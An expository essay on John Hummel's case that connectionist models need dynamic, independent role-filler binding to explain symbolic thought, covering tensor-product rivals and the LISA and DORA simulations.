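# John Hummel's case that neural networks need explicit role-filler binding to model human thought

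## What Hummel claims and the dispute it answers

John Hummel is a cognitive psychologist at the University of Illinois. He holds that human thought is symbolic but runs on a network of neurons, and that a model of the mind must therefore show how a network keeps track of who did what to whom. In "John loves Mary", the relation *loves* has two roles, the lover and the beloved, and John and Mary are their fillers. A record of which filler occupies which role is called a role-filler binding, or variable binding. Hummel claims that a network needs explicit bindings to model human thought. It must be able to make and undo them as it runs, and binding must not change its representations of John, Mary or the two roles.

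Hummel's idea goes back to a 1992 paper with Irving Biederman on how a neural network could recognise shapes. In 1997, he and Keith Holyoak built it into LISA, a model of analogy. Holyoak and Hummel (2000) gave the argument its general form in "The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture". A 2003 paper extended LISA to inference and generalization, and Hummel returned to the case alone in "Getting symbols out of a neural architecture" (2011). Hummel and Heaton (2026) amended the argument in "From basic affordances to symbolic thought", released in 2025, where they ask what lets human brains reason symbolically when most other animals cannot.

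### Symbols and networks

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something else. A symbol system is a set of symbols that can be joined by relations into larger expressions, together with processes that act on those expressions. For example, reordering the symbols in *loves (John, Mary)* gives *loves (Mary, John)*, and a rule written for *loves (x, y)* applies to both. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in the 1970s that human intelligence is the product of a physical symbol system, and for some years most cognitive scientists treated the idea as an axiom.

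A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the activity it receives and sends a signal that depends on the total. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. The weights are the network's only memory, and learning means adjusting them, often by back-propagation, a procedure that compares the network's output with the correct one and changes the weights to reduce the error.

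Many of these networks use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The patterns for *dog* and *cat* overlap because dogs and cats have much in common, so whatever the network learns about dogs carries over in part to cats. Inconclusive evidence of a dog can produce a weak or partial version of the dog pattern. By contrast, a bare symbol is either present or absent, and nothing in the symbols "dog" and "cat" records what the two animals share.

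In the mid-1980s some connectionists concluded from these advantages that networks could explain cognition without any symbol system. This view, eliminative connectionism, is Hummel's main target. Part of the dispute was over whether a symbol must be a single unit that stands for a concept, in which case networks with distributed representations have none, or can be anything that designates something. Holyoak and Hummel prefer the wider definition, under which these networks have many symbols, and don't pursue the question further. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2003) also sets the question aside, and divides symbol-manipulation into three separable hypotheses. Two of these are that the mind represents abstract relationships between variables and that it has recursively structured representations. Hummel's case bears most directly on the first.

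### From systematicity to the jealousy rule

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on eliminative connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compared two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A&B" and another labeled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The labels are only for the reader, and changing them doesn't affect how the machine runs. The classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape. That string contains "A" as a part, so a single operation that writes P when given any expression of the form P&Q works for "A&B", "C&D" and far longer expressions.

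Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the fact that a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book, by contrast, could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought follows the same pattern as a native language, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. It is easy to explain if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, but mysterious if each thought is a separate, unstructured state.

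Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from the unlimited number of sentences that a speaker could in principle understand, but a connectionist could simply reject that idealization. The argument from systematicity requires much less idealization, because it concerns what people do with four-word sentences.

They also argued that conjunctive coding, which uses a separate unit or pattern for each combination of role and filler, doesn't solve the problem. A network with one feature for John-as-agent and another for John-as-patient can tell the two sentences apart. But John-as-agent is no more similar to John-as-patient than to "has a handle", and nothing explains why a mind that has one feature should have the other. Holyoak and Hummel make the same objection, using "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The two thoughts involve the same relation and people but differ in who fills which role, and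 a model has to capture the similarity and the difference at the same time.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that it was unfair to charge connectionists in general with leaving out structure. They argued that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks, so it could not be the principal point of disagreement. Hummel partly accepts this reply. He and Holyoak cite several such attempts and approve of their aim, but they disagree with the builders of those networks about what a binding must do. This question is narrower than Fodor and Pylyshyn's and easier to settle.

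Holyoak and Hummel give the example of a rule about any three people: if the first loves the second and the second loves the third, then the first is jealous of the third. Given "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves George", anyone can conclude that John is jealous of George. A reasoner does this by matching John to the first person in the rule, Mary to the second and George to the third, and keeping those matches when applying the "then" part. The overall resemblance between the facts and the rule suggests at best that somebody is jealous of somebody. If instead George loves Mary and Mary loves John, the facts contain the same people and the same relation, but George is jealous of John.

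The inference also depends on Mary being the same person in both facts, the beloved in one and the lover in the other. A reasoner cannot check this if its code for Mary-as-beloved has nothing in common with its code for Mary-as-lover. Holyoak and Hummel grant that a network can learn the right answer for cases it has trained on, but they say it has no basis for extending the answer to new people.

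The example also works without a rule. Someone who knows only that Alice loved Sam, that Sam loved Betty, and that Alice was jealous of Betty can match John to Alice, Mary to Sam and George to Betty, and reach the same conclusion by analogy. The reasoner can then arrive at the jealousy rule itself by keeping what the two cases share and dropping the rest. Hummel treats analogy as the natural test of his theory because each step requires the reasoner to know who fills which role.

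### The three requirements

In the chapter, Holyoak and Hummel argue from these examples that the mind is a symbol system, so a model without symbol systems cannot be a model of the mind. But they also hold that the mind's symbols have distributed meanings and exist in a network. They call this position symbolic connectionism and set three requirements for a model that would satisfy it.

A binding between a role and its filler is dynamic if the system can create and destroy it as needed, so that John is the lover in one thought and something else in the next. It is independent if it does not change the representations of the role and filler. Written notation binds by position, so putting "John" in the first slot of *loves (x, y)* makes him the lover without altering the word. The units of a network, like neurons, cannot move from slot to slot, so the network must tag bindings some other way.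 Holyoak and Hummel favour timing, with the units for John firing in synchrony with the units for the lover role.

They support independence by citing memory experiments from 1968 and 1972, in which people could use one constituent of a stored structure to retrieve the whole. They add that people can apply a rule to any new case. Both suggest that John remains recognisable whichever role he fills. Whether this requires the same units each time is a further question, and the argument with rival schemes such as tensor products, which bind a role to a filler by multiplying their patterns together, depends on the answer.

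A binding carried by the timing of neural firing disappears when the firing stops. To remember next week that John loves Mary, the system needs a static binding in long-term memory. For this, Holyoak and Hummel accept conjunctive coding, in which units are dedicated to particular combinations. The stored record must respond when the same proposition comes up again (recognition) and be able to restore the original firing pattern (recall). They ask whether a computer's hard drive and working memory differ in a similar way, but leave the question open.

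The theory takes distributed representation of meaning from the connectionists. New situations rarely match exactly what a person already knows, but a rule about loving should still apply to some degree to a case of adoring, and a half-remembered episode should come to mind when something similar happens. Representing similar meanings with overlapping patterns makes this possible.

Symbolic programs such as ACT-R and Soar, two general models of cognition, fail the requirement of distributed meaning, and so do networks that give each concept its own unit. Many networks meet the requirements for storage and meaning, but Holyoak and Hummel think most distributed models fail the requirement of independence. Nearly all the controversy about Hummel's case concerns this last requirement.

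### Why the network matters

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to building a symbol system out of network units. They argued that such a network would merely implement a classical architecture, and that psychologists would learn no more about thinking from it than from biophysics. They pointed out that a computer is also made of many elements that pass signals and switch at thresholds, yet nobody concludes that its programs consist of spreading excitation.

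Holyoak and Hummel reply with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what function a system computes and which representations and procedures it uses to compute it. They agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that the mind manipulates symbols. How it does so is a separate psychological question, and they think implementing symbols in a neural network changes the answer, because the network has to do work to bind roles to fillers.

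In classical notation, binding needs no extra mechanism. The theorist writes "John" in a slot, and can do so as often as needed, with as many other names and relations. A network that binds by synchrony needs some process to make the right units fire in step and, which is harder, to keep them out of step with every other bound group. Only so many groups can stay out of step at once, so the design implies a limit on working memory that a classical theorist has to add by hand. This limit applies to the number of separate bindings, not to the number of units within a synchronized group.

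This is a good reply, but a classical theorist can respond to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that people stumble over "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" because an unlimited competence interacts with limited resources, and they say there are plausible classical accounts of why such sentences are so demanding. Hummel's account has the advantage that the resource limit comes from the binding mechanism itself, though the number of bindings a person can hold also depends on how finely neurons can divide up time.

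Holyoak and Hummel see another advantage in their kind of model. Without dynamic binding it reduces to simple association, so one framework can describe both symbolic and non-symbolic thinking. This is useful to them because they disagree with Fodor and Pylyshyn about animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals without language are generally systematic too, so an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should be able to learn the reverse. Holyoak and Hummel find strong evidence of systematicity only in higher primates, above all in humans.

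### How systematic is human thought?

The argument assumes that people are systematic. *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) reviews reasons to think that they are less so than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Readers effortlessly use the surrounding word to identify an ambiguous letter. They also adjust automatically to the different roles of "flies" and "like" in "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". In psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people must work out which cases could break an if-then rule. They manage easily when the rule is about who may drink in a bar, but do much worse when the same problem is stated abstractly.

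The standard classical defence is that people have the competence but sometimes fail to show it. O'Reilly and colleagues are unconvinced, noting that commercial symbolic AI programs had well-known trouble with common sense even though engineers built them to have as few performance limits as possible.

Hummel has a better reply, because the symbols in his theory carry meaning. He and Holyoak accept that "loves" has a slightly different sense in "John loves Mary" and "John loves chocolate". But they think a theory should start from the fact that John and loving keep their identity from one binding to the next, and can then explain the differences in sense. Without that constancy, it is hard to explain how anyone knows that the John who loves Mary is the John whom Rover bit, or how a fact learned about him in one setting attaches to him in another. This reply handles "flies" and "like" fairly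 well, but the Wason result is harder to answer. A defender could suggest that familiar content reminds people of a familiar case, from which they then reason, but that is only an outline of an explanation.

O'Reilly and colleagues also concede that people can learn logic and algebra, and can see the flaw in arguing that a feather cannot be dark because it is light and what is light cannot be dark. They say that these abilities need explaining and that the connectionist networks of the 1980s do not explain them. Their most systematic model keeps roles separate from content. For each role in a sentence, one set of units in a simulated prefrontal cortex stores the address of another set that holds the word. After training, the network could handle a word in a role in which that word had not appeared during training. This is close to what Hummel asks for but not identical, because each storage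 site has to learn separately to encode the words it may hold, so different units would seem to represent a word when it moves to another site.

Their remaining objection, the most serious for Hummel's account, is about learning. Symbolic abilities take years to develop, often with explicit teaching, and they have limits at every stage. An adult can multiply 42 by 17 by a general method, but does worse as the numbers grow. Such capacity limits are to be expected from Hummel's design. The slow development is harder to explain, because LISA has its binding mechanism from the start, and in the simulations of the 2000 chapter Holyoak and Hummel also supplied the relational concepts it used. They admitted they could not yet fully explain how people discover such concepts. DORA, a successor to LISA by Leonidas Doumas, Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer, addresses that gap by learning relational concepts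 from examples.

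## The mathematical argument against tensor products and associations

If a network keeps John's pattern the same in every role, it needs some other way to mark which role he fills. Hummel's 2011 paper sorts modelers' responses to this problem. Some modelers abandoned networks for traditional symbolic models. Others denied that the mind represents relations symbolically at all. The rest tried to represent role-filler bindings in a network, using either conjunctive codes or dynamic bindings that leave roles and fillers unchanged. Hummel accepts only the last of these, and he argues that the best way to bind dynamically is to add the pattern for the role to the pattern for the filler. Holyoak and Hummel give the mathematical reason in their 2000 chapter, where they compare adding patterns with multiplying them.

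### Multiplying and adding

The simplest conjunctive codes need a new unit for every new combination of role and filler, but tensor products do not. Each role and filler is represented by a vector, a list of the activity levels of a group of units. To bind a role to a filler, the network multiplies every number in the role's vector, a, by every number in the filler's vector, b, and puts the results in a grid, where the entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. The same grid can hold any role with any filler, so the network can make and undo these bindings as it runs. Holyoak and Hummel accept that tensor products are dynamic in this sense, but they object that the bindings are not independent of what they bind.

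In their example, the vector for *run* is [1,1,0,0,0,0] and the vector for John is [0,1,0,1,0,1]. The grid for *run (John)* has 36 cells. Its first two rows are copies of John's vector and the other four contain only zeros. Suppose *walk* is [0,1,1,0,0,0], which shares one active unit with *run*, and *eat* is [0,0,0,1,1,0], which shares none. The grid for *walk (John)* has copies of John's vector in rows two and three, so it overlaps with *run (John)* only in row two. The grid for *eat (John)* has them in rows four and five, so it has no active cells in common with *run (John)*, even though a person looking at the grids can see John's pattern in all three.

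Holyoak and Hummel measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for exact opposites. For two tensors, one made from a and b and the other from a′ and b′, the cosine is the product of the cosines of their parts:

cos(ab, a′b′) = cos(a, a′) × cos(b, b′)

Under binding by synchrony, the units for the role and the filler fire together, so the pattern at that moment is the sum of the two vectors. If roles and fillers have separate units, the similarities add:

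cos(a + b, a′ + b′) = (a·a′ + b·b′) / (‖a + b‖ ‖a′ + b′‖)

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors element by element and summing the results, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. For *run (John)* and *walk (John)*, the roles share one active unit, the fillers share three, and each combined pattern has five, so the cosine is 4/5. The table adds Mary, whose vector, [1,0,1,0,1,0], shares no active units with John's.

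| Compared with *run (John)* | Tensor product | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| *walk (John)* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *eat (John)* | 0 | 0.6 |
| *run (Mary)* | 0 | 0.4 |
| *eat (Mary)* | 0 | 0 |

The exact synchrony scores depend on how many units are active. John counts for more than the role here because he has three active units and each role has two. The zeros in the tensor column don't depend on the number of active units. By the tensor measure, *eat (John)* and *eat (Mary)* are equally unlike *run (John)*, even though *eat (John)* shares a person with it and *eat (Mary)* shares nothing.

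Holyoak and Hummel liken multiplication to a logical AND and addition to a logical OR. A network may need either one, depending on the task. A memory of John running should respond to John running but not to Mary running, so it needs AND. But a fact learned about John while he is running should still hold when he is eating. If a network learns that fact by attaching a response to the active cells of the *run (John)* grid, the response will not carry over, because the *eat (John)* grid activates none of those cells.

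They also consider the case where two roles are exact opposites and so are their fillers. The two minus signs cancel, so the tensors are identical, with a cosine of +1, whereas the synchrony formula gives −1. This case is less damaging in practice because units with activity between 0 and 1 can't produce opposite vectors. The usual way of building tensor products also excludes it, because the vectors for different roles must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A milder version is still possible, since two roles with a cosine of −0.5, filled by two things with a cosine of −0.5, give tensors with a cosine of +0.25.

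### Getting John back out

A tensor product preserves the filler. Multiplying the grid for *run (John)* by the vector for *run* gives [0,2,0,2,0,2], which is John's vector doubled. In effect, this retrieves who is running. Multiplying the same grid by *walk* gives John's vector unchanged, and multiplying it by *eat* gives zeros.

Holyoak and Hummel describe this procedure themselves, but answer that a tensor can produce one part of a binding when cued with the other without explicitly representing either part. The distinction matters if later processes work directly on the grid, as in the example of the fact about John. If the network queries the grid first, it gets the same John every time, and whatever it has learned about him applies. So the demand for explicit representation is a claim about what is available to later processes. A network that relies on recovery needs an extra step before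 each comparison, a cue for that step and somewhere to put the result.

A defender of tensors could therefore say that the grid only has to represent the binding, and that the simple vectors can represent similarity. Holyoak and Hummel reply that even the simple vectors change from one role to another. In the scheme they have in mind, *loves (John, Mary)* is a three-dimensional block, with one axis for the relation and one for each argument. John the lover is a pattern on one set of units and John the beloved is a pattern on another, so the two have no units in common even before any multiplication. With six units per axis, the block has 216 cells, and a relation with three arguments, such as *sells*, would need 1,296.

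This is a good objection to schemes with one axis per argument, but it does not apply to the scheme of Paul Smolensky, the cognitive scientist who introduced tensor products for variable binding in 1990. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, represents a structure as a sum of grids, each a filler multiplied by a role. "John loves Mary" becomes John times lover plus Mary times beloved. All the fillers come from one vector space, so John has the same vector whether he is the lover or the beloved, and 36 cells are enough however many arguments the relation has.

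Smolensky also shows that only one set of bindings can have produced a given sum if the role vectors are linearly independent and the filler vectors are too. If the vectors for lover and beloved overlap, multiplying by lover returns John with some of Mary mixed in, and the network needs an adjusted cue to separate them. Six units can hold at most six linearly independent vectors, so a mind with many thousands of concepts would need at least as many filler units as concepts to keep the filler vectors linearly independent.

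### Smolensky's answer on similarity

The two sides agree on the mathematics, since Smolensky uses the same product rule. If the vectors for lover and beloved are orthogonal, John times lover is orthogonal to John times beloved. If the vectors for John and Mary are orthogonal as well, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have a cosine of 0. A tensor built only from those bindings misses the similarity that Holyoak and Hummel say any model must capture.

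But the theorist can choose which roles to include. Smolensky treats a string of letters as a set of bindings to several relations. One relation records which letter is in each position, and another records only which letters occur. CAB and AB have no letter in the same position from the left, but they differ by only the C in which letters occur. He proves that when the vectors for different fillers and roles are unrelated and of equal length, the distance between two tensors reflects a weighted count of such mismatches.

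The same method works for John and Mary. If each also fills a general role, "takes part", then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" share two of their four bindings, and their cosine rises to 0.5. Smolensky treats the choice of roles as a question for experiments, so adding a role need not be an arbitrary fix. For example, a patient with brain damage who is spelling a list of words may insert letters from earlier words. These letters tend to keep their position counted from the end of the word as well as from the beginning, which suggests that the mental code for spelling uses both kinds of position.

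Embedded sentences are harder. In Smolensky's scheme a structure is a branching tree, and the role for a deep position is the product of the roles on the way down to it. Each depth has its own dimensions, so John in "John loves Mary" shares no units with John in a clause after "Mary believes that", much as Holyoak and Hummel complain. Smolensky's remedy is a fixed set of connections that extracts the embedded clause and gives it the same form as a main clause. The full scheme needs infinitely many dimensions, so any real network can only represent structures down to some depth.

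### Computing without taking the structure apart

Smolensky's more ambitious reply is that a network can often transform a whole structure without recovering its parts. For example, a set of connections that swaps the vectors for lover and beloved, and leaves the filler side of the grid unchanged, turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" in one step. It works for any other pair of people, including people who did not appear in the network's training, because the connections act on all fillers in the same way. Smolensky proves that a network can compute a large class of functions on trees this way, built by taking branches apart, rejoining them and replacing symbols.

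This means that low similarity need not lead to poor generalization. The tensors for two strangers in the lover role can have a cosine of 0, and the exchange will still work for both. For the jealousy rule, similar connections could carry John and George into the conclusion, but they could not check that the person John loves is the person who loves George. That check requires comparing a filler from one fact with a filler from the other, which means multiplying two changing patterns together. A tensor network can do this, but it needs more than one fixed set of connections.

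The proof also doesn't cover where the right connections come from. In a set of slides, Smolensky (2019) says that distributed vectors can hold bound variables and recursive structures, but he explicitly presents this as a claim about knowledge and processing, not learning. McCoy (2025) fills part of this gap in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*. He starts from the apparent paradox that linguists describe sentences as symbolic structures while neural networks represent them as vectors. In his tensor products, the role and filler vectors are learned rather than specified by hand. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether they use such codes.

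Smolensky and Hummel still disagree about what happens between input and output. Smolensky holds that the input and output are symbol structures, but that no procedure over symbols describes how the network gets from one to the other. Hummel thinks people reason by matching particular roles and fillers. The geometry of the vectors can't settle this, because both kinds of network could give the same answers. Evidence about how people reach their answers, and where they go wrong, is more relevant.

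### What the timing does

Addition also has a problem. The sum of the vectors for John, lover, Mary and beloved is the same whoever loves whom, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have a cosine of 1. Only timing distinguishes them. In "John loves Mary", John and lover fire at one moment and Mary and beloved at another. The addition formula compares individual moments, not whole propositions.

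Holyoak and Hummel argue that a network needs a tag that can vary independently of which units are active and how strongly. In principle the tag could be anything, and they give the example of spray-painting bound units the same color. One earlier model used imaginary numbers. They prefer time because it was the only proposed tag that seemed at all neurally plausible, and they cite recordings of synchronized firing in the visual cortex and in frontal areas. These recordings show that neurons synchronize, but not that the brain uses synchrony to bind John to a role in a thought.

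Including the timing gives a fairer comparison with tensors. Suppose a grid has a row for each unit and a column for each moment. For "John loves Mary", the first column holds John plus lover and the second holds Mary plus beloved. For "Mary loves John", the first holds Mary plus lover and the second holds John plus beloved. If all the vectors are unrelated and of equal length, the cosine between the two grids is 0.5, the same as for the tensor with the extra "takes part" role.

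Written as a formula, synchrony is a kind of tensor product. It multiplies each role and each filler by a moment in time, whereas Smolensky multiplies them by each other. The case against multiplication in general is therefore weaker than it looks from the formulas. Hummel's scheme has the advantage that a filler always activates the same units, so later processes can use it without first extracting it from the binding. But each binding needs a separate moment, so the scheme can hold only a few at once. Smolensky's scheme can hold many, but it needs many more units, and later processes must recover or transform what those units hold.

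### Compressed tensors

Because tensors grow so quickly, some modelers compress them. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1991) add up the cells of the grid along its diagonals to produce a vector only as long as the originals. In the running example, this reduces 36 numbers to six. In Jordan Pollack's recursive autoassociative memory (1990), a network learns to do the compression.

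Holyoak and Hummel argue that compressed tensors inherit the trade-off between binding and identity and have a further problem. Many different grids compress to the same vector, so the bindings can't be recovered from the vector alone. For example, if a diagonal adds up to 1, any of its cells could have been the active one.

This is correct, but a decoder can usually use more information than the compressed vector contains. It can produce a noisy version of John, compare it with a stored list of known vectors and choose the closest. The errors grow as the vector holds more bindings. The method also requires John to be on the list already, which is awkward for a theory of how people apply rules to things they have never encountered.

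### Associations

The numbers in a tensor can also serve as connection weights. Hebbian learning multiplies role activity by filler activity in the same way when it strengthens connections between units that are active together. If the grid for *run (John)* is a set of weights between role units and filler units, it is an ordinary association in which activating *run* activates John.

Associations are a poor way to store several thoughts at once. Suppose a network stores "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves George" by linking roles to people. The lover role has links to John and Mary, and the beloved role has links to Mary and George. The same links would result if John loved George and Mary loved herself. A network can avoid this confusion by giving each fact its own place in a larger structure, but then that structure, rather than the associations, keeps the facts apart.

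A binding that exists only as a connection weight is also not yet part of the thought the network is representing. Units respond to the activity that reaches them, and a weight has no effect until something activates one end of the connection. Doumas, Holyoak and Hummel argued in a 2006 commentary that associations between roles and fillers could not be a complete account of binding. The commentary addressed "neural blackboard" architectures, in which connections between groups of neurons bind words to places in a sentence. Hummel still needs lasting conjunctive codes for long-term memory, so he objects only to using them for the thought a person is having now.

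Hummel made a similar distinction in a dispute about learning. Ramscar, Yarlett and colleagues (2010), in *The effects of feature-label-order and their implications for symbolic learning*, reported a simulation and two experiments with people on how the order of objects and their labels affects learning. People learned to discriminate between categories better when the objects predicted the labels than when the labels predicted the objects. The paper drew conclusions from this about language and symbolic thought. Hummel did not dispute the experimental result, but replied that it concerns association learning, which is not symbolic. A person can learn that a label goes with certain features without learning to combine the label with others in a larger expression. He also argued that the effect bears no more on how symbols get their meaning than any other constraint on learning categories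 does.

### Coarse conjunctive codes

A conjunctive code doesn't need a separate unit for each combination. In a coarse code, each unit responds to several combinations, and the pattern of activity across units shows which one is present. For example, a unit might respond to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. A red circle beside a green square would activate it, but a red square beside a green circle would not. Together with units for the individual colors and shapes, a few such units can distinguish many scenes.

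In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (2001), O'Reilly and Busby proposed such representations as an alternative to synchrony. They were responding to the objection that conjunctive codes need too many units and are too specific to generalize. Their network learned about pairs of objects on a four-by-four grid. It had units for the objects, their locations and the relation between them, and other units for asking questions such as "what is above?" After training on a quarter of the possible combinations of scene and question, it answered about 95% of the rest correctly.

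The network handled three times as many combinations as it had seen, with no timing mechanism, which counts against the claim that conjunctive codes generalize badly. Hummel objects that it can identify the object that is above but not the object below it, because it has no way to specify the second argument of the relation. It therefore cannot represent "x is above y" as one structure and infer from it that x might fall off y. He adds that the network had already been trained on the features of the objects in its test questions, so it was interpolating between familiar cases. A stronger test would use objects with unfamiliar features and require the network to identify both arguments of the relation.

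## Simulations with LISA and the human data beside them

Hummel and Holyoak's model of analogy, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), meets part of that test because it can apply a rule to an object that shares no features with anything in the rule.

### How LISA holds a proposition

LISA has four layers of units. The lowest layer contains semantic units, which stand for features such as *human*, *adult* and *female*, and a concept is a pattern over many of them. The second layer has one unit for each object and one for each role. In the third layer, each role-binding unit links one role to one filler, and in the fourth, each proposition unit links the bindings that make up one proposition. For *larger-than (nucleus, electron)*, one binding unit links the nucleus to the larger role, another links the electron to the smaller role, and a proposition unit links these two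 binding units.

The upper three layers are LISA's long-term memory, and they use the conjunctive codes that Hummel accepts for storage. Each remembered situation has its own units in these layers, but all situations share the semantic units, so activity in the units for one situation can spread to the units for another.

When a proposition enters working memory, its unit excites both binding units, which inhibit each other. Random noise makes one slightly more active, and it suppresses the other. If the binding unit for the nucleus stays active, it activates the units for *nucleus* and *larger*, and their features fire together. Each binding unit also has an inhibitory unit that shuts it off after about 12 to 25 milliseconds, which lets the other binding unit fire. Hummel and Heaton liken the slower rhythm of the proposition units to brain activity at about ten cycles a second. With those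 timings, four to eight bindings could fire in turn during each cycle.

A proposition can also fill a role, as in "Mary knows that the nucleus is larger than the electron". The unit for the inner proposition then fires in sync with the role of the known thing, while its own bindings stay inactive. Otherwise the nucleus and the electron would both fire in sync with that role, and their firing would not show which was larger.

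Shared features let one situation bring another to mind. To reason from one to the other, LISA must also find and store which elements of the two correspond, a process called structure mapping. It does this with connections that strengthen when two units in different situations are active together and turn negative when one is active without the other.

### The identity function

The identity function is the rule that the output matches the input. A person who has learned to answer "1" with "1", "2" with "2" and "3" with "3" will almost certainly answer "4" with "4", and will readily extend the rule to words. Marcus used this task to argue that a network without variables cannot generalize this way.

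Holyoak and Hummel gave LISA the rule as two propositions, *input (X)* and *output (X)*, where X had no features in common with any number or word. The two roles shared one feature, *role*, and each had one of its own. The problem was a single proposition, *input (1)*. LISA solved it in four steps:

1. The problem's units for *input* and 1 fire together. Their features excite the rule's *input* unit more than its *output* unit, which shares only the feature *role*. The *input* unit wins the competition and silences *output*.
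2. The rule's *input* unit excites the binding unit above it, which excites X. Because X and 1 are now active at the same time, a connection grows between them. A negative connection forms between the rule's *output* unit, which was silent, and the problem's *input* unit.
3. The rule now becomes the source of activity. When *output (X)* fires, X activates 1 through the new connection, but *output* inhibits *input*, the only role in the problem.
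4. With every role in the problem inhibited, LISA recruits a new unit. It connects this unit to the features active at that moment, *output* and *role*, and joins it to 1. The problem now contains *output (1)*.

LISA also gave the right answer for 2, 3, "flower" and "Mary". The features of a flower made no difference, because the match starts from *input*, which has the same features whatever fills it.

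Holyoak and Hummel argue that a tensor network would have no such starting point, since its code for a role changes with the filler. But in Smolensky's scheme, a fixed set of connections could move any filler from the input role to the output role, much as such connections can swap lover and beloved. Holyoak and Hummel accept that a tensor network might solve the task by using its grid as a set of weights, though they think it would then generalize no better than an ordinary network. The identity function simulation is therefore good evidence that binding by synchrony can support a general rule, but not that a general rule requires synchrony.

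LISA can also learn the rule from one pair of examples. Holyoak and Hummel gave it *input (1)* with *output (1)*, and *input (2)* with *output (2)*, and it matched 1 to 2. They also gave it an empty third situation, in which it recruited new units as the units for the two examples fired. The new units could connect only to very active features. The feature *number* received activity from both examples, while the features specific to 1 or 2 received activity from only one, so the new object unit connected only to *number*. This produced a rule about numbers, *input (number)* and *output (number)*.

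This rule also worked for "flower", which shared no features with *number*, so when LISA compared the rule with the flower example, the new object unit connected to no features. This gave the model the rule with X.

### What the modelers supplied

In the first demonstration, Holyoak and Hummel gave LISA the rule. They defend this by saying that nobody could give such a rule to an ordinary network. A modeler can wire each input unit to the matching output unit, but the network will then copy only what its fixed set of units can represent. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because the copying network also handles new patterns, and LISA can handle an object only after a modeler has given that object a unit and put it in a role. Their better answer is that LISA can learn the rule from examples.

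Holyoak and Hummel give more weight to the objection that they supplied the predicates *input* and *output* themselves. They reply that adults already have concepts such as "the response I am supposed to give", and that a theory still has to explain how people use them.

The examples also help LISA in a less obvious way. LISA uses the same unit for an object wherever it occurs within one situation, so *input (1)* and *output (1)* already encode that the input and output are the same thing. LISA extends this relation to new objects without having to detect it in the examples.

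DORA, LISA's successor, models how predicates are learned. It compares objects and keeps the features they share, much as LISA does when it forms a rule. For example, comparing two large animals can produce a separate unit for *large*, which the model can then bind to other things. When *large* and *small* repeatedly occur together, DORA can join them into a relation with two roles. This account fits the gradual shift in childhood from reasoning about features to reasoning about relations. In the 2008 model, however, the researchers still supplied the features. Hummel and a colleague later generated LISA's features automatically, but the results were very hard to interpret and impossible to control precisely.

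### Seventeen simulations

Hummel and Heaton examine which of LISA's abilities matter for symbolic thought. The accepted draft of their paper is dated 20 August 2025, and the final record lists the paper under 2026 in *Psychological Review*, a journal of the American Psychological Association.

They started with the 1997 version of LISA and kept its dynamic binding. In some versions they removed structure mapping by setting the learning rate for mapping connections to zero. In some they removed multi-place predicates, which hold two or more roles together as one structure, by replacing *larger-than (x, y)*, for example, with separate predicates *large (x)* and *small (y)* that had the same features. The four resulting architectures had binding alone, binding with structure mapping, binding with multi-place predicates, and all three.

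Each task presented two objects and a memory of a similar situation. The model had to infer an affordance, which is something an object allows an animal to do. It succeeded if the affordance's feature fired in synchrony with the right object. None of the architectures could build whole new propositions, something LISA had done with *output (1)*.

| Task | Binding only | With multi-place predicates | With structure mapping | With both |
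|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a cat walk on this table? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Can this toy go on top of this box? | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Will this stick get termites out of a mound? | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Where does the water go in this new coffee maker? | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The cat's memory contained a large, flat shelf it could walk on and a vase it could not. All four architectures matched the table to the shelf, and the added abilities did not slow them down.

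In the toy task, memory held a mouse that was smaller than a breadbox and could go on top of it, and a fork that could not go on top of anything. The toy shared four visual features with the fork but only three with the mouse, so feature matching alone gave the wrong answer. The size relation corrected this because the toy and box formed one structure, as did the mouse and breadbox. In the seventeenth simulation, Hummel and Heaton ran this task on an extra version of the binding-only model that had the relation in memory but could not perceive it, and the model failed.

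The new stick in the termite task had the shape of a stick that had worked and the color of one that had not. Models with mapping began by linking it to the useful stick by shape. Because each object could have only one counterpart, that link later outweighed the misleading color.

The last task combined the two difficulties. The new coffee maker had its water tank above the filter basket, while the remembered one had them side by side. A model had to use the relation between the parts to match the two tanks, then remember the match to infer where to pour the water.

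### How this changes the theory

In the 2000 chapter, a symbolic network without dynamic binding was capable only of simple association. Hummel and Heaton now place many animals between association and symbolic thought. Researchers have recorded synchronized firing in monkeys, cats and insects, and a cat in an unfamiliar room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on. Hummel and Heaton conclude that dynamic binding is necessary but not sufficient for symbolic thought.

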